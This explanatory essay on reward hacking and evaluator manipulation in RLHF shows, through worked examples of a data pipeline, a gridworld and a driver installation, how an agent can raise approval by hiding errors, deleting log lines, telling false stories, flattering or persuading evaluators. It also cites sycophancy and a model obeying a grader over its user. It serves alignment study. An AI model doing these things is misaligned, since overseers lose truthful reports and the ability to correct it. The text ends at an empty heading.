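# Shaping what evaluators believe versus shaping what evaluators want

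## What can an AI system change to win approval?

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems partly by having an evaluator score the systems' work, then using training or selection to favour whatever scored highly. The evaluator can be a paid rater, a user, a supervisor or another AI model. Approval is the score the evaluator gives, and it depends on what the evaluator believes happened and what the evaluator wants. A system can usually raise approval by doing better work. It can also raise approval by influencing the evaluator's beliefs, for example by tampering with a test or reporting only the good news, which gives a false picture of the work but leaves the evaluator's preferences unchanged. Or it can influence those preferences, changing what the evaluator wants so that the same known facts score higher.

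A system is approval-seeking when it chooses actions for the approval they will win rather than for the result the evaluator wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this can be impossible to see in a model's behaviour. If the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards the intended behaviour, a model pursuing the grader's judgment acts just like one pursuing the intended goal. They act differently only when the grader rewards something else. In one transcript from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. The researchers hand-picked this transcript, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

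### From comparisons to behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward is set by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to a state of the world or a description of one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for a tactful email or a clear explanation, but most people can pick the better of two emails. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability.

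The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Developers start with a language model that only continues text and fine-tune it on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies like an assistant. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), record which answer each person prefers, and train a separate model to predict those choices. This reward model replaces the reward function that nobody could write. It reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the assistant writes answers to more prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

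Turning choices into numbers takes a little statistics. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, assumes that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged.

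The judge can also be an AI model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent, which explains much of the appeal of AI feedback. As a rule of thumb, he says, human judgments are noisy with little bias, while AI judgments are consistent and share a bias.

### Why approval is only a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. RLHF uses two proxies, and either can fail. The reward model stands in for the evaluators' approval, and their approval stands in for good work.

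The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it can misjudge answers unlike any in that set, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such answers. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model scored them highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a version of the standard graph of this pattern, from Gao and colleagues. As training carries a model further from its starting point, the reward model's score keeps climbing, while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model rises, peaks and falls. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, though a better one. Bai and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they split preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised an assistant against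 one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, the assistant's gains no longer carried over to the other reward model. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the assistant drifts from its starting point, which slows this kind of failure but doesn't eliminate it.

More data and better reward models narrow the gap between the reward model and the evaluators, but not the gap between the evaluators' approval and good work. *Position* (2026), an argument for training AI on people's considered aspirations, observes that users name honesty among the qualities they value most in an AI system, yet the feedback they give mid-conversation rewards the opposite. In a well-known case from April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model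 warmly agreed. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives more weight to sounding supportive than to being accurate. Even a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would pass on this fault.

### The approval formula

A short formula describes what the evaluator contributes:

A = Σₛ B(s | o) × R_θ(s)

Approval is the average of the scores the evaluator would give to each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks that outcome is.

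- s is what happened: the repaired database, the half-finished code. The sum Σₛ runs over all the possibilities the evaluator considers.
- o is what the evaluator saw: logs, test results, a demonstration, the system's own report.
- B(s | o) is the evaluator's belief, the probability the evaluator gives to s after seeing o.
- θ (theta) is what the evaluator wants.
- R_θ(s) is the score that an evaluator with those wants would give to s if s were known for certain.

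The formula combines ideas from two papers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a human who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares courses of action by how good they are on average under that belief. The human's wants are fixed. The θ comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), where the AI system's actions can change it. In that paper, θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluation, including beliefs and emotions. The formula above uses B for beliefs and θ only for wants.

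What actually happened affects A only through o. An agent gains nothing from excellent work that nobody can see, and bad work that produces the same observations as good work gets the same score. This carries over to training. Lang and colleagues show that when each course of events produces a fixed set of observations, the reward model in RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns A, which measures how good events look to the evaluator and can differ from how good they are.

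An AI system can therefore raise A by improving s, by corrupting o or B, or by changing θ. A similar division exists when the reward function is in a machine rather than in a person's head. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an agent that interferes with the information a reward function receives from one that interferes with the function itself.

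### The data pipeline

Suppose an AI agent maintains a data pipeline, software that collects records overnight and loads them into a company's database. The agent's manager wants no errors and would give a score of 10 out of 10 to a clean run and 2 to a run with errors in 5% of the records. The manager never inspects the records and relies on a log where the pipeline writes a line for each error it catches.

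One night, 5% of the records come out wrong. If the agent does nothing, the log fills with error lines, the manager is certain the run was faulty, and A = 2. The agent has other choices.

It can fix the errors. The log is then quiet. A quiet log does not quite settle the matter, because logging sometimes breaks, so the manager puts the chance of a clean run at 90%:

A = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

It can leave the errors in place and delete the log lines that show them. The manager sees the same quiet log, holds the same 90% belief, and gives the same score:

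A = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

Or it can leave both the errors and the log alone and persuade the manager that a 5% error rate is fine. Suppose the manager comes to want less, and would now give a faulty run 9. The manager knows exactly what happened, so there is nothing to average:

A = 1 × 9 = 9

| What the agent does | Records wrong | What the log shows | Manager's belief that the run was clean | Approval (A) | Score for the actual run under the manager's original wants |
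|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | Errors | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Fixes the errors | 0% | No errors | 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| Hides the log lines | 5% | No errors | 90% | 9.2 | 2 |
| Persuades the manager | 5% | Errors | 0% | 9 | 2 |

The last column shows what the manager cared about at the start, which training on approval does not use. Fixing and hiding tie at 9.2, and would tie whatever numbers the manager used, because both produce the same o. In practice, hiding may score higher because repairs can fail. If repairs succeed only seven times in ten and a failed repair leaves the error lines in the log, fixing averages 0.7 × 9.2 + 0.3 × 2, or about 7.0, while hiding still scores 9.2.

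How much an agent gains by hiding errors depends on how far the manager trusts a quiet log. If b is the probability the manager assigns to a clean run after seeing a quiet log, then A = 2 + 8b. A suspicious manager with b at 0.25 gives the agent that hides errors only 4. The same manager also gives only 4 to the agent that fixed them, so suspicion alone doesn't distinguish the two. Lang and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which an agent installing graphics software can discard its error messages. Their version includes a penalty for hiding errors, and hiding is no longer worthwhile for the agent if the user is sceptical enough.

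Deleting lines corrupts o. The agent could instead influence B by leaving the log intact and telling the manager that the error lines came from a test. A manager who thinks this is 80% likely gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The manager also observes the false explanation, so the distinction between o and B is not sharp. Both methods mislead the manager without changing what the manager wants.

Changing what the evaluator believes is not always corruption. An agent that has fixed the errors might attach an independent check of the records, which raises the manager's belief from 90% to 100% and A from 9.2 to 10. Approval rises because the manager's belief has become more accurate. Persuasion can also be innocent. The manager may have asked for perfection without knowing what it would require, and may be glad to hear the case for accepting less. The formula measures how much θ changes, but not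 whether the manager had good reason to change it.

### Hiding and persuading as escalations

In its mild form, approval-seeking leaves the evaluator unchanged, as when a chatbot pads its answers because raters like length. The pipeline agent goes further when it deletes log lines or persuades the manager, because it now acts on the process that produces the score. This is why people describe both as escalations of approval-seeking. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar boundary, reserving the word "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process and excluding the mere gaming of a reward function. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering with the reward function as an advanced form of specification gaming, which means scoring highly without completing the intended task. It also cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in environments that were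 easy to game and found that sycophancy could generalise to more egregious kinds of gaming. This is some evidence that mild gaming can lead to severe gaming, though only in models deliberately trained on gameable tasks. Whether systems falsify beliefs before they alter preferences is still an open question. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms, which are crude compared with current AI models, may already be shifting users' emotional states to collect more likes. If so, they are doing it without having had to falsify anything first, which would contradict that order.

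## How can influence on beliefs be told apart from influence on preferences?

Deleting the log lines and persuading the manager both raise approval, but through different causal routes. Causal influence diagrams show such routes as nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its reward, and circles all other variables. A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow leads to a decision and shows information the agent has when it decides.

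The pipeline example needs a square for the agent's action, a diamond for approval, and circles for what happened (s), what the manager saw (o), what the manager believes (B) and what the manager wants (θ). The agent's three options then follow three paths:

- Fixing the errors: action → s → o → B → approval
- Deleting log lines: action → o → B → approval
- Persuading the manager: action → θ → approval

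Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its reward. Changing θ can therefore be an instrumental goal only if θ lies on a path from a decision to the reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and this manager may be too stubborn to persuade. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the same criterion to a recommender system that picks posts to maximise clicks. Users' opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing them.

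### Fake diamonds and flipped rewards

Everitt and colleagues use two parameters to separate the ways an agent can interfere with its reward. Θ^R determines what the reward function rewards, so the reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ^Rₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world. Θ^O determines how the world appears to the reward function, so the observation at time t is O(Sₜ; Θ^Oₜ).

An agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected that function to match the one they intended. These conditions typically require the agent to leave alone the function's source code and the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world beyond what the designers intended. For example, a robot may turn its head but may not hold a photograph in front of its camera.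 The camera would still accurately show the photograph, just as an edited log accurately shows the lines left in the file, but the observation would no longer track what the evaluator cares about in either case.

The example is a gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves from tile to tile, pushing rocks and diamonds. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area.

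In the version with a modifiable reward function, one tile controls the value of a diamond and another the value of a rock. Each value flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on its tile. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, and visiting a "user" tile corrects them. The agent is supposed to visit the user tile and avoid the two value tiles. An agent that maximises reward instead sets both values to +1 and collects everything. It then receives 3 per step for having one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, while the intended reward function would give −1.

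In the version with a modifiable input, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to that view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fakes and walking to the goal area. The reward function is unchanged and still rewards only diamonds, but it counts the fakes as real ones.

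An agent can influence a human evaluator in the same two ways. Taping pictures to the lens corresponds to corrupting o, and flipping the reward tiles corresponds to changing θ. But Everitt and colleagues assume a single, fixed intended task, so they can always compare the current settings with the correct ones. With people, there is no such reference for comparison. A manager who demanded perfection in January and accepts a 5% error rate in June may have been misled by the agent's arguments, or may have learned something about the business. The gridworld also puts the two kinds of tampering on separate tiles, whereas a single sentence can change both what a manager believes and what the manager wants.

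The labels also depend on whose scoring counts as the reward function. If an agent deceives a rater whose answers train a reward model, Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the reward function, since the agent has corrupted the feedback that trains it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, consider a recommender whose reward function is a fixed rule that counts clicks. When this system changes a user's opinions, it changes the environment rather than the reward function, so they call this "transition tampering". If the human's own judgment is the reference point instead, the agent influenced the rater's beliefs and the recommender influenced its user's preferences.

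### The full-information check

Everitt and colleagues note that anyone can query a reward function on any input, while the link between the world and the observation is harder to probe. Human evaluators can answer queries too, so someone can show the manager everything that happened and ask for the score again. The score should fall if the agent won approval by giving the manager a false picture, but stay the same if the agent changed what the manager wants.

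Others have come close to this test. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, mention a supervisor who "approves but would disapprove if they knew better". Carroll and colleagues suggest one could score an AI system's actions as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

In the approval formula, full information puts all the probability on what really happened, so there is nothing left to average. Call the manager's original wants θ₀ and the wants after the agent has acted θ₁. The excess of approval over what the work deserved at the start then splits in two:

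A − R_θ₀(s) = [A − R_θ₁(s)] + [R_θ₁(s) − R_θ₀(s)]

The left bracket is the part that disclosure removes, and the right bracket is the part due to changed preferences. The table applies this to the pipeline and adds an agent that hides the log lines and persuades the manager to give a faulty run a score of 9. That agent's approval is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9.

| What the agent does | Approval (A) | Score after disclosure | Score under original wants | Removed by disclosure | Due to changed wants |
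|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the errors | 9.2 | 10 | 10 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Hides the log lines | 9.2 | 2 | 2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Persuades the manager | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Hides and persuades | 9.9 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 | 7 |

Honest work gains from disclosure. In the last row, hiding the errors adds little because the persuaded manager hardly minds them any more. The split in that row also depends on which is corrected first. Restoring the manager's original wants before disclosing the errors would attribute 7.2 to the false beliefs and only 0.7 to the changed wants.

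Disclosure provides the score under the manager's present wants. The score under the original wants has to come from an earlier record, such as the manager's rating of an imaginary faulty run, made before the agent starts work. Without that record, the check can reveal that the manager had false beliefs, but it can't distinguish a manager whose standards have slipped from one who was always lenient.

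The check relies only on behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. If an agent would act the same either way, its behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes. This is a problem for supervision because, if the pipeline agent persuades the manager to give every run a 10, the scores no longer show whether the manager thinks the runs are clean.

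### Are beliefs and wants separate?

The check changes the manager's beliefs about the run, on the assumption that the manager's wants stay the same. This fits the Humean theory of motivation. Engel (2015) explains in *Une croyance nommée désir* that the theory treats beliefs and desires as distinct states, so any belief can accompany any desire. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation*, the usual contrast is that beliefs function to represent the world accurately, while desires function to get the world to match them.

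Some philosophers hold that wanting to do something is just believing that one has reason to do it. David Lewis raised a decision-theoretic objection to reductions of this sort in *Desire as Belief*. Others distinguish belief from desire but add a third state, the judgment that something is good. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, such a judgment can lead a person to act without any prior desire for the thing.

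If either group is right, a manager who comes to accept a 5% error rate may just have acquired a new belief, that 5% is good enough. The check can allow for this by limiting B to beliefs about what happened. Inspecting every record can settle whether 5% of them are wrong, but not whether 5% is acceptable. "Preference" then has to include beliefs about what is acceptable.

Philosophers have also proposed far more demanding versions of the check as accounts of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's account, which says a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" and made no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt's version keeps only the desires that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as going over all the available facts that bear on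 a desire, repeatedly and vividly, to see whether the desire remains. Such reflection could undo changes that ordinary disclosure leaves in place. The manager might already know that 5% of the records are wrong, but stop accepting that error rate only after picturing the customers who will get the wrong bills.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) reports, is that our limitations help shape how we value things, so an account that removes those limitations also removes part of the perspective it was meant to consult. Murphy also reports the objection that the desires of such idealised selves would have no authority over us. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers five objections, including the complaint that reconstructing informed preferences is unfeasible, though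 it grants that serious conceptual and practical challenges may remain. Supervising an AI system requires less, because the manager needs only a finite list of facts about the work and about what the agent did to win approval, which someone can provide.

### Hard cases

A false claim can make a change in beliefs look like a change in preferences. Suppose the agent falsely tells the manager that all the company's competitors tolerate 5% errors, and the manager would now rate a faulty run 9 instead of 2. Showing the manager the bad records makes no difference, since the manager already knew about them, so the manager's preferences seem to have changed. But if the manager goes back to 2 after learning the truth about the competitors, the new standard depended on the lie. Disclosure therefore has to cover the agent's claims as well as its work. If the manager has grown used to errors and still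 gives a 9 after the correction, the agent has used a false belief to change the manager's preferences, and has influenced both.

The false claim can even be about the evaluator's own preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they had never made. In experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps, and some defended positions opposite to their own. A rater in this situation is wrong about θ itself. If told about the swap, the rater might return to the original preference, or might already have been persuaded by their own arguments.

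Framing can affect a score even when it doesn't change what the evaluator believes. If an agent can report either that 95% of the records are right or that 5% are wrong, a manager who learns the same thing from both reports may still score the cheerful one higher. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can sway people through peripheral cues rather than the merits of an argument. Disclosure can't reverse this effect, because the agent hid nothing, so under a disclosure check the extra approval would count as a matter of what the manager wants. Repeating the question in different words is more informative, because if the score drops, the framing affected one answer without creating a lasting preference.

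An agent might flatter a manager by saying that only an experienced leader could see past a few errors. This may put the manager in a better mood and raise the run's score. The manager isn't mistaken about the records and would still approve after seeing all the work, though perhaps not after learning that the agent pays everyone the same compliment. The full-information check classifies influence by whether approval survives disclosure of the work, so it groups flattery with honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead classifies by method, defining manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. Under that definition, flattery that clouds the manager's judgment belongs with lying rather than honest argument. Someone worried about manipulation needs both classifications.

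Accurate new information can rightly change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the agent correctly shows that nobody uses the faulty records and that fixing them would delay payroll by a week. The manager now gives the faulty run 8, and still gives it 8 after full disclosure. On one reading, the manager ultimately wants the same thing as before, a pipeline that serves the company, and has only learned more about how to get it. Whether or not that reading is right, the check correctly finds no false belief, but it can't distinguish this manager from one whom the agent wore down with constant complaints.

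Better mathematics may not help answer this question. Carroll and colleagues compare an AI system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist with an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman into exercising. Neither person wants the influence beforehand, but both endorse it afterwards. The two cases have the same formal structure, yet many people would condemn the first and approve of the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

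**Preferences constructed on the spot.** The manager may never have thought about error rates until someone asked for a score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on work by Slovic and others, which found that people often build a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. It distinguishes such preferences from non-attitudes, where the person has no underlying preference, and from systematic variation, where answers depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the options. In all three cases, the manager has no settled θ₀ for the check to compare with. An agent can also steer the answer without saying anything false, by choosing which considerations to bring to the manager's attention.

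Disclosure also raises new considerations, so a changed score doesn't prove that the old one rested on a mistake. Asking again without disclosing anything provides a useful control. If the manager's scores vary between 6 and 9 from day to day, a drop from 9 to 6 after disclosure is weak evidence of deception.

### Formal accounts that combine the two

The best-known formal accounts of preference change do not distinguish beliefs from preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans state in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues put all of these into θ, along with emotions, because they define a person's reward function as whatever the best current method would infer from that person's feedback, and current methods do not separate them. For example, a method that assumes people know what they are doing may infer that an unskilled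 chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to treat a change of belief about the world as a change in the reward function, but they expect the two to be very hard to separate. A result about "preference change" in either framework may therefore be partly or wholly a result about beliefs.

An argument by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the distinction is unnecessary. In REALab, a simulated 3D world, an agent collects apples and receives its reward through objects it can move, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart determines the reward. Kumar and colleagues argue that moving a block can represent tampering with the reward function itself as well as with its output, because corrupting the output at every step is no different from changing the function, provided that the agent observes the same feedback.

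Their argument is about outputs, but it extends to inputs. Suppose the pipeline agent earned the same scores by hiding log lines every night as by persuading the manager. Training that uses only the scores would reinforce both behaviors equally, so the equivalence holds as a claim about what training rewards.

The two still differ for the people supervising the agent. One difference is how long the effect lasts, which the blocks illustrate. Suppose the base block sits at 0 and the system records a reward of 1 by placing the other block at 1. If the agent pushes that other block to 4, the reading is 4 until the system records the next reward and repositions the block. If the agent instead drags the base block to −3, the reading is also 4, but every later reading will be 3 too high. Hiding log lines is like pushing the other block, because the agent has to do it every night, and the score drops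 to 2 on the first night it fails. Persuading the manager is like dragging the base block, because the agent doesn't have to do it again.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their two-block design can shift all later feedback by a constant but can't permanently raise it for particular observations only. The design therefore can't represent the change in that manager, who now gives faulty runs 9 instead of 2 but still gives clean runs 10.

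The two kinds of influence also differ in how evaluators respond to disclosure. The condition of identical feedback covers only what the agent has observed so far, so later feedback can differ. If both managers see the faulty records, the one who trusted an edited log goes from 9.2 to 2, while the persuaded one stays at 9. The response to disclosure is a more reliable guide than persistence, since a false belief can last for years if nobody corrects it, and a framing effect may be gone by the next question.

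## Why does training on approval reward a false picture of the work?

The pipeline agent would lose the approval it won by hiding errors if the evaluator learned about them, but ordinary training doesn't reveal them. The evaluator scores what it can see, and training acts on that score. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF favours under these conditions. In their argument, the agent can learn to hide errors by trial and error, without understanding the evaluator or intending to deceive anyone.

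### What RLHF learns from partial observations

In their model, an agent acts over several steps, passing through a sequence of states, s. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the return, G(s), which measures how good the whole sequence is by the evaluator's standards. The agent sees every state, but the evaluator sees only observations, o, such as a log. As in the approval formula, the value of a log, V(o), is its average return under the evaluator's belief, B(s | o). The evaluator's choices between two logs follow the Bradley–Terry curve, with V in place of the reward model's scores.

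Standard RLHF works backwards from such choices. If the evaluator prefers one log 73% of the time, the algorithm infers that one sequence is worth a point more than the other. For an evaluator who saw everything, that point would be a difference in G, and enough comparisons would recover G up to an added constant. But this evaluator saw only logs, so the point is a difference in V. The algorithm therefore recovers

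G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

where O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. G_obs is approval, A, applied to a whole sequence of events, so it measures how good the work looks.

Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the average of G over everything that policy π might lead to, and J_obs(π) is the same average for G_obs. The evaluator wants a high J, but training selects for a high J_obs.

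Real people don't calculate averages over possible histories, and their mistakes don't follow a neat curve. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, agreed with Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the curve is a generous assumption, because it lets the algorithm read exact strengths of preference from the evaluator's mistakes. The problems arise even with that assumption, and a different way of choosing wouldn't always avoid them. Lang and colleagues construct a case where the best action usually looks identical to a mediocre one but occasionally leads to a visibly bad outcome. If the evaluator prefers how the two actions usually look, training picks the mediocre action, which never leads to the bad outcome. If the evaluator prefers how the bad outcome looks, training picks that outcome directly.

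*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) offers some evidence that people's feedback depends on their beliefs. In a study with human participants, priming their beliefs about an agent's capabilities produced a statistically significant change in the preferences they gave. Those beliefs were about what the agent could do, not what it had done in a particular run.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

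For any sequence of events, the evaluator may think the work better or worse than it was. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are averages over everything the policy π might lead to. They define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy. In the theorem, the reference policy is the one that is truly best for the evaluator.

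A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. Emmons's example is a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the reference but also a lower J. The same child might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents can see him working. This informs them better, but the cleaning takes longer and he keeps walking in front of the television.

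The errors concern only the return, so an agent doesn't count as deceiving people when it leaves them ignorant of facts that don't matter to them. Filan pointed out an odder consequence, which comes from the choice of reference. A policy that leaves the evaluator with false beliefs doesn't count as deceptive if the truly best policy would leave the evaluator with larger errors.

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each sequence of states always produces the same observations. Let π_obs be a policy that is best under the RLHF objective but not truly best, and let π* be a policy that is truly best but not best under the RLHF objective. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

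The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any sequence, so G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻. Taking averages gives J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) for every policy. Writing this for both policies and subtracting gives

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

The right side is how much better π_obs looks plus how much worse it actually is. Both amounts are positive, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If overestimation has gone up, this is deceptive inflation, because π_obs also looks better. If underestimation has gone down, this is overjustification, because π_obs is also worse.

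*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) restates the result as a minimum size for the error. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J. A worse policy can score highest only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the loss in true return.

The theorem doesn't cover ties. In the basic pipeline example, fixing errors and hiding them looked equally good, so the truly best policy was also one of the policies that looked best. The theorem applies once repairs sometimes fail, because hiding errors then looks strictly better than trying to fix them.

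The policy that looks best to an evaluator isn't necessarily overrated. To adapt one of Lang and colleagues' examples, suppose an agent can do work worth 10, which the evaluator can't tell apart from a disaster worth −30, or work worth 6, which the evaluator can't tell apart from work worth 4. An evaluator who considers both possibilities in each pair equally likely values the first pair at −10 and the second at 5. If attempts at the work worth 4 sometimes end in the disaster, training selects the work worth 6, even though the agent could have done the work worth 10. A full-information check would raise the score from 5 to 6, so it wouldn't reveal a problem. The check can miss overjustification completely, because the evaluator may already have an accurate picture of the work the agent did. It doesn't compare that work with the work the agent could have done.

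### Hiding an installation error

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads a log of the work. The agent can attempt the CUDA installation normally, so that the log shows either success or an error, or it can discard error messages by adding a short piece of code to the command. If the installation succeeds, the log shows the success with or without the added code.

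The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding itself. If the log includes the drivers but nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error. Let q be the probability that the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure. The evaluator then values the work at (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4 − r), which simplifies to 1 − q(5 + r).

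| After installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return (G) | How it looks (G_obs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 | 1 − q(5 + r) |
| CUDA installs successfully | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error left visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − q(5 + r) |

Hiding makes a difference only when the installation fails. It then pays if 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

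q < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who thinks it 80% likely that a silent log conceals a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures. A visible error is certainly bad, while a silent log might only mean that the agent stopped. A stronger dislike of hiding lowers the threshold, to 50% when r = 5 and 20% when r = 20. But the evaluator never sees a hidden failure and so can't punish one directly, which means that raising r only lowers the evaluator's opinion of silent logs.

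Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, with r = 1 and q = 0.5. Leaving errors visible has a true average return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent average is the same. Hiding them has a true average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but an apparent average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore selects hiding because it looks 1 point better, although it is actually 0.5 points worse. These differences add up to 1.5, the average overestimation error, as follows from the proof.

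If q rises above 5/6, RLHF selects the visible installation, which is the right choice in this example. Suspicion helps, though it didn't in the pipeline example, because a successful installation appears in the log.

The evaluator's suspicion does harm when the installation is likely to fail. Below a one-in-three chance of success, the possible gain of 10 doesn't justify the risk of losing 5, so the agent should stop after the drivers. Suppose the chance is 10%, r = 1 and q = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1, but it leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Attempting it with errors hidden looks worth about −2.9. RLHF therefore selects the visible attempt. The agent is overjustifying, because it attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to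 show that it isn't hiding a failed one.

This second case remains a problem however suspicious the evaluator is, because a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while a hidden attempt occasionally produces a success message. A suspicious evaluator gets pointless visible attempts instead of the hidden failures a trusting one gets. Filan suggested seeing overjustification as a downside of worrying about deception, and Emmons agreed. He also saw something hopeful in it, since the same training that rewards hiding failures rewards showing the evaluator what went well.

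In the paper's other example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default installation logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as skipping NumPy, though the evaluator values it 5 more. The agent can also produce a long, detailed log that proves the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not read it. If installation has a 50% chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1, the result depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that a log without errors came from a successful default installation. Above 30%, RLHF selects an agent that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, RLHF selects an agent that produces the long log. It never selects the default installation, which is what the evaluator wants.

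### The experiments

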